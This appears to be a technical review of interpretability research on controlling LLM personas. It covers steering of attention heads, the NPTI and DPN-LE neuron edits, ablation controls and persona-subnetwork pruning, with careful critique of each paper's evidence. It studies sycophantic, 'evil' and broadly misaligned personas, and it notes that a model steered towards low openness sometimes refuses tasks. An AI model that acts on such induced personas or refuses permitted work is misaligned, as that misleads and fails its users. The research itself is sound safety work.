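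### Choosing heads with probes and perturbations

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced PAS, a method that fits a model's answers to an individual user's personality. PAS selects attention heads using probes, small classifiers that predict a trait from a head's output, then shifts the output of those heads while the model generates text. It needed about a sixth of the time of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that retrains the model for each user. However, a successful probe shows only that a head's output correlates with the trait.

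*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) chose heads by their effect instead, perturbing each head of Llama-2-13B and measuring how much the scores of sycophantic answers changed. Only a few scattered heads had a large effect, and they attended strongly to the user's objection, "I don't think that's right." The paper then fine-tuned just those heads, a method it calls pinpoint tuning. This reduced sycophancy about as much as fine-tuning the whole model did, with less damage to general abilities.

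Pinpoint tuning shows that training these heads is an effective way to give the model a new behaviour. Training other heads might have worked just as well, so the result is little evidence of where the sycophancy came from unless tuning an equal number of other heads works worse. The selected heads also attend substantially to the rest of the user's message, so they probably have other functions too.

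Later work on sycophancy has moved from training such heads to steering them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) ranked the heads of Gemma-3 by probe accuracy and compared the top 32 with the bottom 32. The top heads attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's disagreement, while the bottom heads spread their attention more evenly. Steering the top heads reduced sycophantic answers, which is better evidence that they influence sycophancy than probe accuracy alone.

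Attention patterns don't reliably identify the important heads, though. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which ablated 96 heads across six layers, the head most specific to sycophancy looked ordinary on all six measures of its attention pattern. The paper also reports that ablating the six most important heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating each one separately. It interprets this as the heads compensating for one another.

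That interpretation is doubtful. If the heads were backups for one another, their joint effect should be larger than the sum of their individual effects. A joint effect of about a sixth of the sum would be consistent with six heads in a chain, where the persona depends on all of them. A ceiling on the measured damage could also explain it.

### Where the persona direction turns

Izawa and colleagues tried to avoid testing heads one by one. They first compared persona vectors across layers to find the point where the persona arises. They used system prompts to produce six personas. Three relate to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three to character (humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist persona that expects to fail).

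Izawa and colleagues took persona vectors from the residual stream and from the input and output of every attention and MLP module. They compared the vectors' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, the direction changes gradually through the early layers, then turns sharply when one attention output is added, at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction stays nearly constant from there to the last layer.

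Such a turn could be a feature of the network unrelated to personas. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged the residual stream over answers to 1,000 ordinary questions and looked for turns there. They found none in Llama at the layer in question, and some similar but much weaker structure in Qwen.

They then steered the output of each attention and MLP part separately, with $\alpha = 2.5$ and prompts that asked for the opposite of the trait. The trait score rose substantially when they steered attention layer 20 in Qwen or attention layer 14 in Llama, though layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect, although other researchers have found single neurons that shift personality traits.

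This comparison used the same multiplier for every layer, but the layers' persona vectors differ in length, so layers with longer vectors received a stronger push. An attention output that turns the whole residual stream is likely to have a long vector, so layer 20 may stand out partly because the experiment pushed it harder.

### The head contribution score

To choose heads within the layer, Izawa and colleagues score each one by how far its output points along the layer's persona vector:

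$$s_{\ell,i} = \big\langle f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^{O}_{\ell,i},\; f(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell)\big\rangle$$

The left side of the product is head $i$'s share of the persona vector, and the right side is the share of the whole attention output. Since the head contributions add up to the attention output, the scores add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} s_{\ell,i} = \big\lVert f(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

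Each score is therefore a share of that total, and shares can be negative. Suppose three heads contribute the vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The attention output is (3, 1), and the scores are 9, 4 and −3, which add up to 10. The third head has a negative score, which means it pushes against the persona.

The highest-scoring heads were 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, and 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads and report that the same heads scored highest for every persona. Ranking the heads by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of their vectors, gave the same result. But to steer hallucination in Qwen, the researchers used heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19, so they needed two sets of three heads to control all six personas in that model.

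Heads that share key and value weights in Qwen normally form consecutive groups of seven, so heads 3 and 5 draw on the same stored values and are less separate than they look. The same is true of the three hallucination heads. Anyone repeating the Llama experiment will need to check how the paper numbers its heads, because one of its head sets for layer 14 includes both head 0 and head 32, which is impossible in a layer of 32 heads.

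Steering each selected head on its own, with $\alpha = 7.5$, raised the trait score. The most effective head depended on the persona, and heads with higher scores tended to have larger effects. As with the layers, part of that relationship is automatic, because each head's vector determines how strongly that head is steered.

### Five ways to steer one layer

The main test compares five ways of steering under two conditions. In one, the system prompt calls for the opposite of the trait, and the goal of steering is to bring the trait out. In the other, the prompt calls for the trait, and the goal is to suppress it.

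| Name of the site | Where the vector enters | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| MLP residual | After the layer's MLP | Persona vector of the residual stream there |
| Attention residual | Between attention and MLP | Persona vector of the residual stream there |
| Attention output | Between attention and MLP | Persona vector of the attention output |
| Three heads | Between attention and MLP | The part of that vector from three heads |
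| Three heads plus opposing heads | Between attention and MLP | The part from those heads and one or two with negative scores |

The middle column gives the effective location, which for four of the five is the same. Steering a set of heads $S$ adds one term to the residual stream after attention:

$$\alpha\sum_{i\in S} f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^{O}_{\ell,i}$$

This term does not depend on the text, so it is a fixed steering vector. Steering three heads overwrites 3 × 128 = 384 numbers at each token but moves the residual stream along a single line.

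For these four sites, Izawa and colleagues' result is about which vector to add, although they present it as being about where to steer. Their explanation may still be right, since a vector built from three heads could well contain less that is unrelated to the persona. But the steering results can't show that the three heads control the persona as components, because a constant bias in the same layer would have the same effect.

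To compare the sites, Izawa and colleagues vary the steering strength and record the trait and coherence scores. For each site, they find the best trait score at or above each minimum coherence level, then average these scores over minimum levels from 80 up to the highest that all five sites reach. On this measure, steering three heads was best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, it came second when the goal was to bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination.

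They also report a more pessimistic version of the measure. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the three heads and the second is for the best of the three sites that use a whole layer or the residual stream. Higher is better in every column, so 100 under "remove" means steering suppressed the trait completely.

| Persona | Qwen, install | Qwen, remove | Llama, install | Llama, remove |
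|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.3 / 3.8 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 6.1 / 4.7 | 99.8 / 84.7 |
| Sycophancy | 31.5 / 24.5 | 90.1 / 83.8 | 23.0 / 19.1 | 90.6 / 58.2 |
| Hallucination | 59.8 / 45.3 | 62.6 / 41.7 | 25.6 / 33.0 | 89.2 / 47.2 |
| Humorous | 40.8 / 13.3 | 100.0 / 88.5 | 47.1 / 20.1 | 100.0 / 88.7 |
| Loser | 9.5 / 8.5 | 99.6 / 97.6 | 23.2 / 24.9 | 99.4 / 95.3 |
| Passionate | 92.8 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 93.1 / 90.5 | 72.0 / 59.1 |

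The three heads do better in all twelve comparisons for removing a trait and in nine of the twelve for installing one. In Llama, the advantage for removal is often large. Installing a trait is much harder, and installing evil essentially fails at every site if the text has to stay coherent. The evidence that three heads control a persona is therefore much stronger for suppressing a prompted persona than for creating one.

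The Llama baselines may also be weaker than they could have been. For every persona, the setup lists layer 14, where the attention output has its largest effect. Izawa and colleagues used layer 16 in their earlier tests of residual-stream steering, as previous work had recommended. If the comparison used layer 14 for all five sites, it didn't test the residual stream at its best layer.

Adding the opposing heads usually made the results worse, although Izawa and colleagues had expected those heads to protect coherence by holding back excessive style. In Qwen, for example, the score for installing humour fell from 40.8 to 12.4. A larger set of heads can therefore do worse than a smaller set within it, so the shortcuts that assume monotonicity are not safe here.

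When used to suppress a trait or bring out a character trait, steering the three heads harmed the model's other abilities less than the other methods did, as measured by MMLU and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. But for bringing out safety-related traits, steering the residual stream sometimes did less harm than steering the heads. Izawa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that harmful answers involve more than style.

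### Whether three heads are enough, and whether fewer would do

Switching heads off tests the heads themselves, because adding a fixed vector to the residual stream can't reproduce the effect. Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that ask for the trait, then set high-scoring heads to zero at every token of the prompt and the answer. They started with heads in layer 20, then added heads from layer 15, followed by layer 19. The trait score dropped sharply. Zeroing random heads caused no such drop, and neither did zeroing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect. A similar sequence across three layers worked in Llama-3.1-8B.

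Coherence and MMLU scores held steady in Qwen, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Weaker instruction following is harder to rule out. Izawa and colleagues say that scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, did not drop for layers 20 and 15, but they make no such claim for layer 19. These personas come from instructions, so a model that follows its system prompt less well would lose the persona even if the heads had no specific role in personas.

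The experiment that removed the persona by ablation thus used heads from three layers, not three heads. Izawa and colleagues chose layers 15 and 19 because steering them also had a notable effect, which conflicts with the claim that the persona arises at a single layer. They plot the trait score as they ablate more heads but set no threshold below which the persona counts as gone. Because they ablated the heads in a fixed order, the experiment doesn't show what ablating only the heads in layer 15 or 19 would do. Some of these heads may be unnecessary, which they could have checked simply by leaving one at a time out of the ablation.

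For steering, the number three comes from the contribution scores, where three heads stand out. Izawa and colleagues did not try pairs of heads or other sets of three. Their own single-head results suggest that, with a modest threshold, one head may be enough for some personas. Settling this within one layer would be cheap. Layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads, so there are

$$\binom{28}{1}+\binom{28}{2}+\binom{28}{3} = 28+378+3{,}276 = 3{,}682$$

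sets of up to three heads. Testing them all on twenty questions would take about 74,000 answers for each persona and steering strength. To make the comparison fair, each set should push the residual stream equally hard, since otherwise the heads with the longest vectors would have an advantage. Even then, the test would find the best fixed vector that can be built from a few heads. To find the heads the model itself depends on, the experimenter would have to run the same search with ablation.

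### Larger models have such heads in several layers

Izawa and colleagues also tried two larger models, with less clear-cut results. In Gemma-3-12B, there is no single point where the persona direction turns. Steering the attention output worked at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. In layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had clearly high contribution scores, but steering head 2 also raised the trait score substantially. Coherence stayed high even at the strongest trait scores, so head steering had less room to improve it.

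In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, steering worked best at attention layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer varied by trait. Some heads had high scores for all the traits, but the scores only partly predicted which heads would work when steered.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers. They also mention architecture as a possible cause, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart because these models differ in both size and architecture. Gemma-3-12B is only 50% larger than Llama-3.1-8B, but it normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream and mixes two kinds of attention layer. Because of that extra normalisation, steering a head in Gemma is not the same as adding a fixed vector to the stream.

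Either way, a search for a small set in these models would have to combine heads from different layers. The contribution score can't rank such combinations, because it measures each head against the attention output of its own layer.

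## Finding the neurons that carry a personality trait

When Izawa and colleagues steered one MLP output at a time, the persona barely changed. But Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, changed Llama-3-8B's personality by editing only MLP neurons, about 20,000 per trait across all layers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, reported almost as strong an effect on the same model with about 711 neurons.

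### PersonalityBench

Both studies use the Big Five, a standard division of human personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has a high and a low pole, such as extraverted and introverted.

Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench, a set of 180,000 questions about everyday situations, or about 36,000 per trait. ChatGPT wrote them by combining items from a 300-item personality questionnaire for humans with topics such as technology and the arts. Each question comes with a description of someone at the high or low end of the trait. The questions describe dilemmas because an extravert and an introvert may give much the same answer to a plain question about weekend plans. A separate test set has about 90 questions per trait.

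A judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for the trait and from 1 to 5 for fluency. Each trait is tested in two runs, one aiming for its high pole and one for its low pole. The published trait score adds the trait rating from the high run to the reversed rating from the low run, so the maximum is 10. An unedited model scores about 6 whatever its personality, because it gets about the same rating $x$ in both runs, and $x + (6 - x) = 6$. Zheng and colleagues measured 5.99 for unedited Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 9 is therefore three quarters of the way from no effect to the maximum.

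### How NPTI chooses and edits neurons

Deng and colleagues call their method NPTI. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a multiplier, which come from its two vectors of input weights. NPTI looks only at the gate. The model answers the questions under descriptions of both poles, and the experimenter counts how often each neuron's gate $g_i$ is positive:

$$\mathrm{Pr}_i = \frac{\text{generated tokens with } g_i>0}{\text{all generated tokens}}, \qquad \delta_i = \mathrm{Pr}_i^{+}-\mathrm{Pr}_i^{-}$$

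A neuron is in the high group if $\delta_i$ is above 10 percentage points and in the low group if it is below −10. Neuron 12,975 in layer 15, for example, is in the high group for agreeableness. Its gate is mostly positive when the model plays an agreeable person and mostly negative when it plays a disagreeable one.

To bring out the high pole, NPTI strengthens the high group and silences the low group:

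$$g_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} g_i+\gamma\,a_{95,i}\,f(\delta_i) & \text{high group}\\ \min(0,g_i) & \text{low group}\end{cases} \qquad f(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Here $a_{95,i}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual values, which scales the boost to what is large for that neuron, and $\gamma$ is 1.4. The weight $f$ is 0.38 for a neuron at the threshold and 0.82 for one with a difference of 30 points. For the low pole, the two groups swap roles.

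NPTI's neuron edit had an average trait score of 9.43, the same as a detailed personality description in the prompt and slightly below fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter (9.61). The neuron edit gave more consistent answers than the prompt, with a variance of 0.49 against 0.83. Five human judges who ranked answers from several methods also put NPTI about level with the detailed prompt and fine-tuning.

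The count of 20,000 neurons depends on the threshold Deng and colleagues chose, and their data don't show that it is the right number. When they lowered the threshold, they selected more neurons, the trait grew stronger and fluency fell. They chose 10 points because fluency levelled off there. When they dropped the weight $f$, so that every selected neuron got the full boost, the trait score hardly changed but fluency fell for most traits. Boosting the neurons near the threshold therefore seems to reduce fluency more than it strengthens the trait.

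Their test of separate layers also raises doubts about the selection rule. The rule selects the most neurons in the deeper layers, but for agreeableness and neuroticism, editing the middle and bottom layers had a larger effect. Editing one layer, or five in a row, never worked as well as editing every layer, which may be why steering single MLP outputs had so little effect.

### How DPN-LE chooses and edits neurons

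Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of NPTI's neurons have little to do with personality. They used 1,000 questions per trait, each once with a description of the high pole and once with one of the low pole. They recorded each neuron's full activation, gate times multiplier, at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Two numbers then describe each neuron:

$$s_i = \bar a_i^{+}-\bar a_i^{-}, \qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{i,+}^2+\sigma_{i,-}^2)/2}}$$

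The first is the difference between the mean activations. The second is Cohen's $d$, the same difference measured in units of the neuron's usual spread. DPN-LE keeps a neuron if $|d_i|$ is above 0.8 and $|s_i|$ is among the largest 0.5%. Neurons with a positive difference form the high group and the others form the low group. The edit changes both:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i \pm \gamma\, s_i$$

with plus for the high pole and minus for the low one. It covers layers 12 to 31, counting from 0, because the activations for the two poles separate clearly from layer 12 on.

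Zheng and colleagues call these neurons trait-exclusive, but they select them without checking what each neuron does in other tasks. The two groups have no neurons in common by definition, since one difference can't be both positive and negative. A network may store more features than it has neurons (superposition), so a neuron with a large difference could easily be necessary for arithmetic too.

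As with the three heads, this edit amounts to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. In layer $\ell$ the vector is

$$\gamma\sum_{i\in N_\ell} s_{\ell,i}\,w_{\ell,i}$$

where $N_\ell$ holds the layer's selected neurons and $w_{\ell,i}$ is a neuron's output vector. DPN-LE is thus equivalent to twenty steering vectors, one per layer, which an experimenter could store as 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 bias values. NPTI's edit can't be rewritten this way, because its effect on the residual stream depends on the multiplier and so on the text.

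### Two neurons scored by both methods

Suppose an experimenter measures two neurons four times under each description. Suppose also that every multiplier is 1, so the gate equals the activation, and that the largest 0.5% of differences in this layer are those above 0.4.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, extraverted | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Readings, introverted | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
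| Share positive | 75% and 25% | 100% and 100% |
| $\delta$ | 50 points | 0 points |
| $s$ | 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.1 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 |
| Usual spread | 0.087 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.15 | 2 |
| NPTI selects it | yes | no |
| DPN-LE selects it | no, $s$ is too small | yes |

NPTI picks neuron A because its sign changes with the persona, although its values are tiny. It misses neuron B, which is always active, but much more so for an extravert. DPN-LE picks B and misses A. NPTI would also make a smaller edit, adding about 1.4 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.14 to A, while DPN-LE at $\gamma = 0.8$ would add 0.8 to B.

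Zheng and colleagues describe their set as a 96.7% reduction compared with NPTI, but this figure compares only the number of neurons in each set. The two methods select neurons by different criteria, so the smaller set may not be contained in the larger one.

### What "711 neurons" and "0.5%" refer to

The figure of 711 neurons is the average for the high group alone. The low group averages 713, and every edit changes both groups, so DPN-LE edits about 1,424 neurons per trait. The NPTI figure of 21,223 also covers only one pole, and the other has 22,140. If the NPTI figures count the two groups in the same way, an NPTI edit changes about 43,000 neurons, which is still about thirty times as many as DPN-LE.

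The 0.5% share applies to each edited layer, where DPN-LE selects about 72 of 14,336 neurons. It leaves the other twelve layers unchanged, so it selects 1,424 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or 0.31%.

The experimenters set this size in advance, since 0.5% of 14,336 is about 72. In layer 12, the 0.8 threshold for Cohen's $d$ removes only 1% to 4% of the neurons that pass the magnitude cut-off. Between 21% and 41% of all neurons in the layer pass the threshold, depending on the trait. A persona description therefore affects thousands of neurons in a single layer, and they can't all be specific to personality.

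### The two methods on the same model

| Llama-3-8B | NPTI | DPN-LE, strongest trait | DPN-LE, $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.02 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| Points lost on GSM8K, high pole | 16.0 | – | 10.3 |
| Points lost on GSM8K, low pole | 40.8 | – | 5.1 |

The unedited model scored 75.4% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. At face value, editing the smaller set preserved arithmetic ability better but made the text less fluent, with nearly the same trait score. The evidence for the loss of fluency is fairly solid, but the evidence for the arithmetic benefit is much weaker.

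Zheng and colleagues copied NPTI's trait and fluency scores from Deng and colleagues' paper, so differences between the two setups could affect the comparison. They also reran that paper's simplest prompt, which asks for a personality with one adjective, and got a trait score of 8.69, compared with 8.39 in the original. The two neuron methods' trait scores differ by about the same amount, 0.32, so that gap may not mean much. Fluency scores for the prompt differed by only 0.11, so the 0.78 fluency gap between the methods is probably real. One likely reason for it is that each neuron in a small set has to be changed more to produce the same trait.

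Zheng and colleagues measured the arithmetic losses with a weaker edit than the one used for the headline trait score. The score of 9.11 appears to use the best strength for each trait and pole, from 0.8 to 1.5, while they measured GSM8K at 0.8. At that strength the text is as fluent as with NPTI, but the trait score is only 8.02, about half of the possible gain. DPN-LE may therefore have preserved some arithmetic ability because the persona was weaker, not because it selected better neurons.

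More seriously, Deng and colleagues had measured NPTI on GSM8K themselves, with the same $\gamma$ of 1.4, and found far less damage. Scores fell by at most 4.1 points from a base of 77.9. The average loss was 1.0 points for the high poles and 2.6 for the low ones, which is less than DPN-LE lost. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, tested a similar edit on the same model and also found moderate losses; the lowest score was 69.3, against a base of 78.8. The claim that NPTI ruins arithmetic needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

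DPN-LE doesn't do better than NPTI on factual questions either. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests on TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy fell by 6.2 and 8.2 points under DPN-LE and by 5.1 and 6.5 under NPTI. A variant that pushes neurons more weakly when their Cohen's $d$ is smaller reduced the losses to 4.0 and 5.9 points.

Some of the lost points may also come from the persona rather than from damage. Wei and colleagues report that a model steered towards low openness sometimes refuses a task, as a closed-minded person might. Deng and colleagues found that their neurotic model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations, and gave more wrong answers. A benchmark score can't show whether a model has lost the ability to do a task, such as arithmetic, or is playing a character who won't try it.

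### How many neurons DPN-LE needs

Zheng and colleagues varied the share of neurons while keeping the strength at 1.0. The scores are averages over the five traits.

| Share of each layer | Neurons per layer | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 14 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | about 72 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | about 143 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | about 287 | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | about 430 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

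Enlarging the set of neurons beyond 0.5% barely strengthens the trait and makes the output much less fluent. For extraversion, going from 0.5% to 1% lowered the trait score from 8.39 to 7.09. As with heads, a larger set does not always have a stronger effect.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that 0.1% of the neurons is too few. But at the same strength, a set with a fifth of the neurons also pushes the residual stream less, so their test changes both the number of neurons and the size of the push. The results at other strengths help to separate the two. With 0.5% of the neurons, a strength of 0.5 gave a trait score of 7.32 and fluency of 9.98, and a strength of 0.8 gave 8.02 and 9.85. The 0.1% set scored 7.55 and 9.90, almost on the line between those two points. Fewer than 300 neurons in total might therefore do nearly as well as 1,424 if each got a harder push. Testing the 0.1% set at a few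 higher strengths would take little compute and would show whether they do.

Increasing the strength helps only up to a point. With the 0.5% set, raising the strength from 1.2 to 1.5 cut average fluency from 8.17 to 5.42 and lowered the trait score from 8.85 to 8.49.

A small set may also be less versatile. On a test of matching 300 real people's questionnaire answers, DPN-LE's error was 6.75 and NPTI's was 3.50. The comparison is uneven because NPTI used each person's answers to a shorter questionnaire and DPN-LE didn't. The same edit can also do well on a questionnaire and poorly in free text. PAS, which steers attention heads, came second on the questionnaire test with an error of 4.41, but its PersonalityBench score of 6.93 was barely above an unedited model's.

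### Moving a probe is easier than moving the output

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared an edit's effect on a model's internal state with its effect on the output. They gave Llama-3-8B the 60 short statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each statement belongs to. This tests whether the model recognises a trait, not whether it shows one.

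To score a neuron, they ranked the 60 statements by its activation and checked how highly the statements for one trait ranked. They then took the top 30% of neurons for each trait, a far larger share than DPN-LE's. To push the model from one trait to another, they set the target trait's neurons to 99th-percentile values and the true trait's neurons to 1st-percentile values.

When Harada and Hamada edited only layer 16, the reading of a linear probe trained to detect the trait in that layer's residual stream moved to the target in over 80% of cases for some traits. The trait that the model named was much harder to change. Even when they edited 30% of the model's neurons (about 138,000), the best success rate was around 50%. Extraversion was the easiest target, and attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead. Edits aimed at conscientiousness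 or openness had little effect.

Editing layer 16 alone controlled the probe but almost never changed the named trait. Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the edit. Alternatively, the probe may read a signal that the model makes little use of when it picks its answer. Either way, a shift in a probe's reading is poor evidence that an edit will change what a model writes, so a search that uses a probe to decide when a set is large enough would stop too early.

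### The selected neurons change with the topic

NPTI pools all the questions about a trait, which assumes that the same neurons matter in every situation. Wei and colleagues applied NPTI's 10-point rule separately to thirty topics, such as money, sports and relationships. The selected neurons and their activation levels varied a lot between topics, and the number of neurons selected in each layer also changed. On a plot of the main directions of variation, the topics for one trait could lie as far apart as two different traits. Related topics lay close together, so the variation isn't just noise.

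They used this in a method called IRIS, which estimates which topics each new question resembles and weights the neurons for those topics more heavily. IRIS scored 9.59 on PersonalityBench, against the published 9.43 for NPTI. On a new test with questions from all thirty topics, it scored 9.26 against 9.09.

These gains are small, and better topic matching may not be the cause. A classifier trained on the topic labels provided the reference topics for checking IRIS's matches. IRIS's two best guesses included the reference topic in 6.1% to 27.2% of cases, depending on the trait and the test. Two random guesses from the thirty topics would include it in 6.7% of cases.

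The evidence that the neurons themselves vary by topic is more convincing, and it complicates the search for a smallest set. A neuron that passes the threshold only for questions about work may fall below it when an experimenter pools all thirty topics, and a neuron that passes in the pool may have no effect on some topics. So a set that controls extraversion in answers about parties could be smaller than one that controls it on every topic.

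### Association and necessity

All of these methods choose neurons whose activity differs between personas, but the difference may be a result of the persona rather than its cause. For example, extraverted answers contain more exclamation marks and words about friends, so neurons that respond to such text will be active more often. NPTI is vulnerable to this problem because it counts activity over the tokens of the answers. DPN-LE avoids it by measuring activity before the answer starts, but its measurements may reflect the wording of the personality description in the prompt.

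Boosting the neurons afterwards tests whether they can produce the trait, not whether the model needs them to produce it. If an experimenter boosts neurons that promote exclamation marks and cheerful words, a judge will probably rate the text as more extraverted, even if the model normally becomes extraverted by another route. Neither study repeated its edit on randomly chosen neurons. Applying DPN-LE's formula to random neurons would be too weak a control, because their values of $s_i$ are small and the formula would barely change their activations.

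*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows that neurons can be strongly associated with a property and still have little effect when changed. It used a probe to pick the 53 to 92 neurons in BERT, an older language model, that best separated human text from AI text. Replacing their activations with averages lowered the detector's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six AI systems that had written the text, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons. The effect was clear only for the sixth system, where accuracy fell by about one point.

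To test whether the selected neurons are necessary for extraversion, an experimenter would prompt the model to be extraverted, hold those neurons at their average values and see whether the trait score falls. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers should lower the score much less. To test whether the selected neurons are sufficient, the experimenter would keep them and switch off the rest. Before this second test, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) switches off all the MLP neurons in the layers concerned, except a few that are always on, to confirm that the prediction changes. If it doesn't, any group of neurons would seem to be sufficient.

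*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies both tests to neurons for arithmetic. Switching off the selected neurons quickly destroyed performance, while switching off as many random ones had little effect. In the late layers, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction. Comparing such a set with the persona neurons would also show whether DPN-LE spares arithmetic by avoiding the neurons that arithmetic uses.

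The closest result for a persona involves a direction in the model's activations rather than a set of neurons. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) removed the persona direction from a version of Qwen2.5 that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice. Harmful answers fell from about 21% to about 10%, but stayed near 22% when a random direction was removed instead, chosen to leave the text equally coherent. About half of the harmful behaviour therefore depends on the persona direction, but thousands of neurons may contribute to that direction.

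Even a set that beats random neurons may not carry the persona. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a group of neurons that passed this test and also worked in new settings, yet showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions tested. The experimenters discovered this only when they replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions. A matching control for a personality trait would use two swaps, one with activations from the same persona answering a different question and one with activations from the opposite persona answering the same question. If the neurons carry the trait, the first swap should leave it largely intact and the second should weaken or reverse it.

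## Cutting a model down to a persona subnetwork

The neuron methods change only a small part of a model. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets most of a model's weights to zero, typically 60%. It reports that the remaining weights, which it calls a persona subnetwork, produce a chosen persona without a persona prompt or further training. Lambert compares the idea to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains sparse subnetworks that can match the whole network on a particular task.

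### How the method scores weights

Ye and colleagues start with a small calibration set of text that shows the persona, such as answers an introvert would give. They draw 128 sentences, run the model on them and record the mean size $A_j$ of every input $j$ to every weight matrix. Each weight then gets the score

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,A_j, \qquad A_j = \text{mean of } |h_j| \text{ over the calibration text}$$

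where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $h_j$ is the value of the input. All the weights that feed one output form a row of the matrix. In a row of $n$ weights, the method keeps the $(1-\rho)n$ with the highest scores, where $\rho$ is the sparsity, the share of weights it removes. It prunes every attention and MLP matrix but leaves the token embeddings and the output layer whole.

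This score is almost the same as the one in Wanda, a method for shrinking models that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. In large models, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

The table shows the score applied to a matrix with two rows and five inputs. At a sparsity of 0.6, two weights remain in each row. Only input 3 differs between the two personas.

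| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size, introverted text | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | |
| Mean size, extraverted text | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | |
| **Row 1, weights** | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.1 | |
| Introvert scores | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 and 4 |
| Extravert scores | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3 and 4 |
| **Row 2, weights** | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
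| Introvert scores | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 and 3 |
| Extravert scores | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 and 3 |

In row 1, the weight of 0.2 is kept because its input is large. Input 3 is stronger for the extravert, so weight 3 replaces weight 1 in that row of the mask. In row 2, the stronger input changes nothing because weight 3 was already in the mask. Each mask keeps four of the ten weights, and the two masks differ in two entries.

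The persona affects the score only through one average per input, and every row uses the same averages. Two persona masks therefore differ only where a change in those averages moves a weight across the cut-off, and the weights with the highest scores will usually be in both masks. This may also be why the method needs so little text. On questions about the series *Friends*, accuracy rose from 29.6% with five calibration examples to 35.7% with 50, and only to 36.7% with 100.

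### The second-order variant

Scoring each weight separately fails when weights cancel. Suppose an output has three weights, 5, −5 and 1, the first two inputs are always equal, and all three inputs have a mean size of 1. The first two weights cancel, so the output depends only on the third. But the three scores are 5, 5 and 1, so a mask that keeps two weights would keep the first two and drop the third.

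SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method that Sun and colleagues use for comparison, takes account of how the inputs vary together. With $X$ as the table of inputs on the calibration text and $\lambda$ as a small constant, its score is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}$$

In the example, this score is close to zero for each of the first two weights, because changing either one could make up for removing the other. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, so after it removes the 5, it changes the −5 to about zero.

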